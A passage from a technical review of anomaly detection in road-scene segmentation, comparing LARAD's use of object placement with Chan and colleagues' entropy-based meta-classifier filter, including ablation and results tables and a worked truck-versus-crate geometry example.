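Mu and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach with the misplaced roadside objects described earlier. The texture of a Cityscapes litter bin is normal for a street scene, so their detector, LARAD, needs another cue, ideally position, to recognise the bin as an outlier.

However, a detector could still separate these bins from ordinary ones by their paste borders, without learning where bins belong. Pasting some bins on the pavement as inliers, much like the control suggested earlier, would help rule this out. The training data also still includes COCO objects, for which foreign texture remains a reliable cue.

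On Road Anomaly, the detector reached 89.4 AP with COCO objects alone. Adding a set of realistic road anomalies raised AP by 2.7 points, and then adding misplaced objects raised it by another two. Mu and colleagues don't give FPR95 for these versions, so the results don't show whether misplaced objects reduce false alarms.

They do give it for changes to the network. LARAD keeps a segmentation network's weights fixed and adds a branch with its own queries for outliers. It directs these queries with a map of uncertain areas, where no known class reaches a probability of 0.9. Another layer relates each image patch to its neighbours.

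| Version of LARAD | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94.1 | 4.0 |
| No separate outlier queries | 91.4 | 5.2 |
| No layer relating neighbouring patches | 92.3 | 6.1 |
| No map of uncertain areas | 93.3 | 5.6 |

The map should help with ordinary trucks. If the network assigns a 95% probability that a patch belongs to a truck, the outlier queries ignore that patch, whatever the truck's outline. They do not ignore a truck recognised with a probability of 80%, and unusual trucks are the most likely to receive these lower probabilities.

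The emphasis on layout also has a drawback. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, LARAD had a higher AP than RbA (77.8 against 70.8) but a higher FPR95 (11.6% against 6.3%). Mu and colleagues say that relying on context makes the model less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

LARAD wrongly flagged a carriage and distant mountains, and only the carriage might look like a box. Mu and colleagues believe unfamiliar texture and layout caused both errors. If they are right, LARAD can still flag an ordinary object partly because its texture is new, even though it was designed to reduce dependence on novel texture. They don't count errors on any vehicle class.

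### Discarding false detections afterwards

Another remedy keeps the outlier map unchanged and filters the regions it flags. In *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk first trained a segmentation network to spread its class probabilities evenly on COCO images. They then flagged every pixel where the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, exceeded a threshold. A second model, the meta-classifier, estimated whether each segment (a connected group of flagged pixels) contained a real outlier.

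The meta-classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each property of a segment by a fixed weight and adds the results. Most of the properties describe the network's uncertainty inside the segment and along its boundary, while others are the average probabilities of classes such as car or person. The geometric properties include the segment's size and the ratio of its interior to its boundary. *Neural Network Meta Classifier* (2024) also lists the segment's centre and features of its neighbourhood.

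On the Lost and Found test set, with the entropy threshold at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the filter had a very large effect.

| Network | False detections, before and after filter | Missed obstacles, before and after filter | F1, before and after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,349 → 412 | 218 → 302 | 0.28 → 0.79 |
| Trained on COCO images | 8,068 → 290 | 191 → 308 | 0.26 → 0.82 |

At this threshold, the filter improved the F1 score far more than outlier exposure did. Even the network that had never trained on outliers reached 0.79 with the filter. But the filter also discarded 117 obstacles that the second network had found.

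None of these experiments tested trucks. Chan and colleagues ignored detections in the background, which Lost and Found doesn't label, including a flagged litter bin. A flagged truck beside the road would therefore neither count as an error nor help train the filter. According to the appendix to the 2020 version of the paper, the removed false detections were rather small, and even a single wrong pixel counted as a false detection.

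A filter trained this way might well keep a flagged truck. A truck has much more interior relative to its boundary than small specks or thin strips along class borders do. *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (2019) uses a closely related measure, the area divided by the length of the boundary. This is 10,000 / 400 = 25 for a square 100 pixels wide, and about 5 for a strip of the same area that measures 10 pixels by 1,000. If low values usually mean a false detection in the training data, the filter will learn to keep large, compact segments.

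Adding labelled trucks to the filter's training data could reverse this and cause the more dangerous error. With the 2,000-pixel focal length used in the perspective calculations, a square crate 1 metre wide at 20 metres and the square back of a truck 2.5 metres wide at 50 metres both span 100 pixels, so they have the same size and the same ratio of area to boundary. If the filter learned that segments with these properties are usually trucks, it could discard the crate.

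Position can separate the crate from the truck in this example. With the camera 1.5 metres above flat ground, the crate's centre lies 100 rows below the horizon and the truck's only 10. Uncertainty and class probabilities may help too, and Chan and colleagues found that entropy influenced their filter's decisions most. Relative size was among the first twelve properties selected in their analysis, so geometry played some part. They don't report the shapes of the 117 lost obstacles, so it is unclear whether the filter was already discarding boxes.
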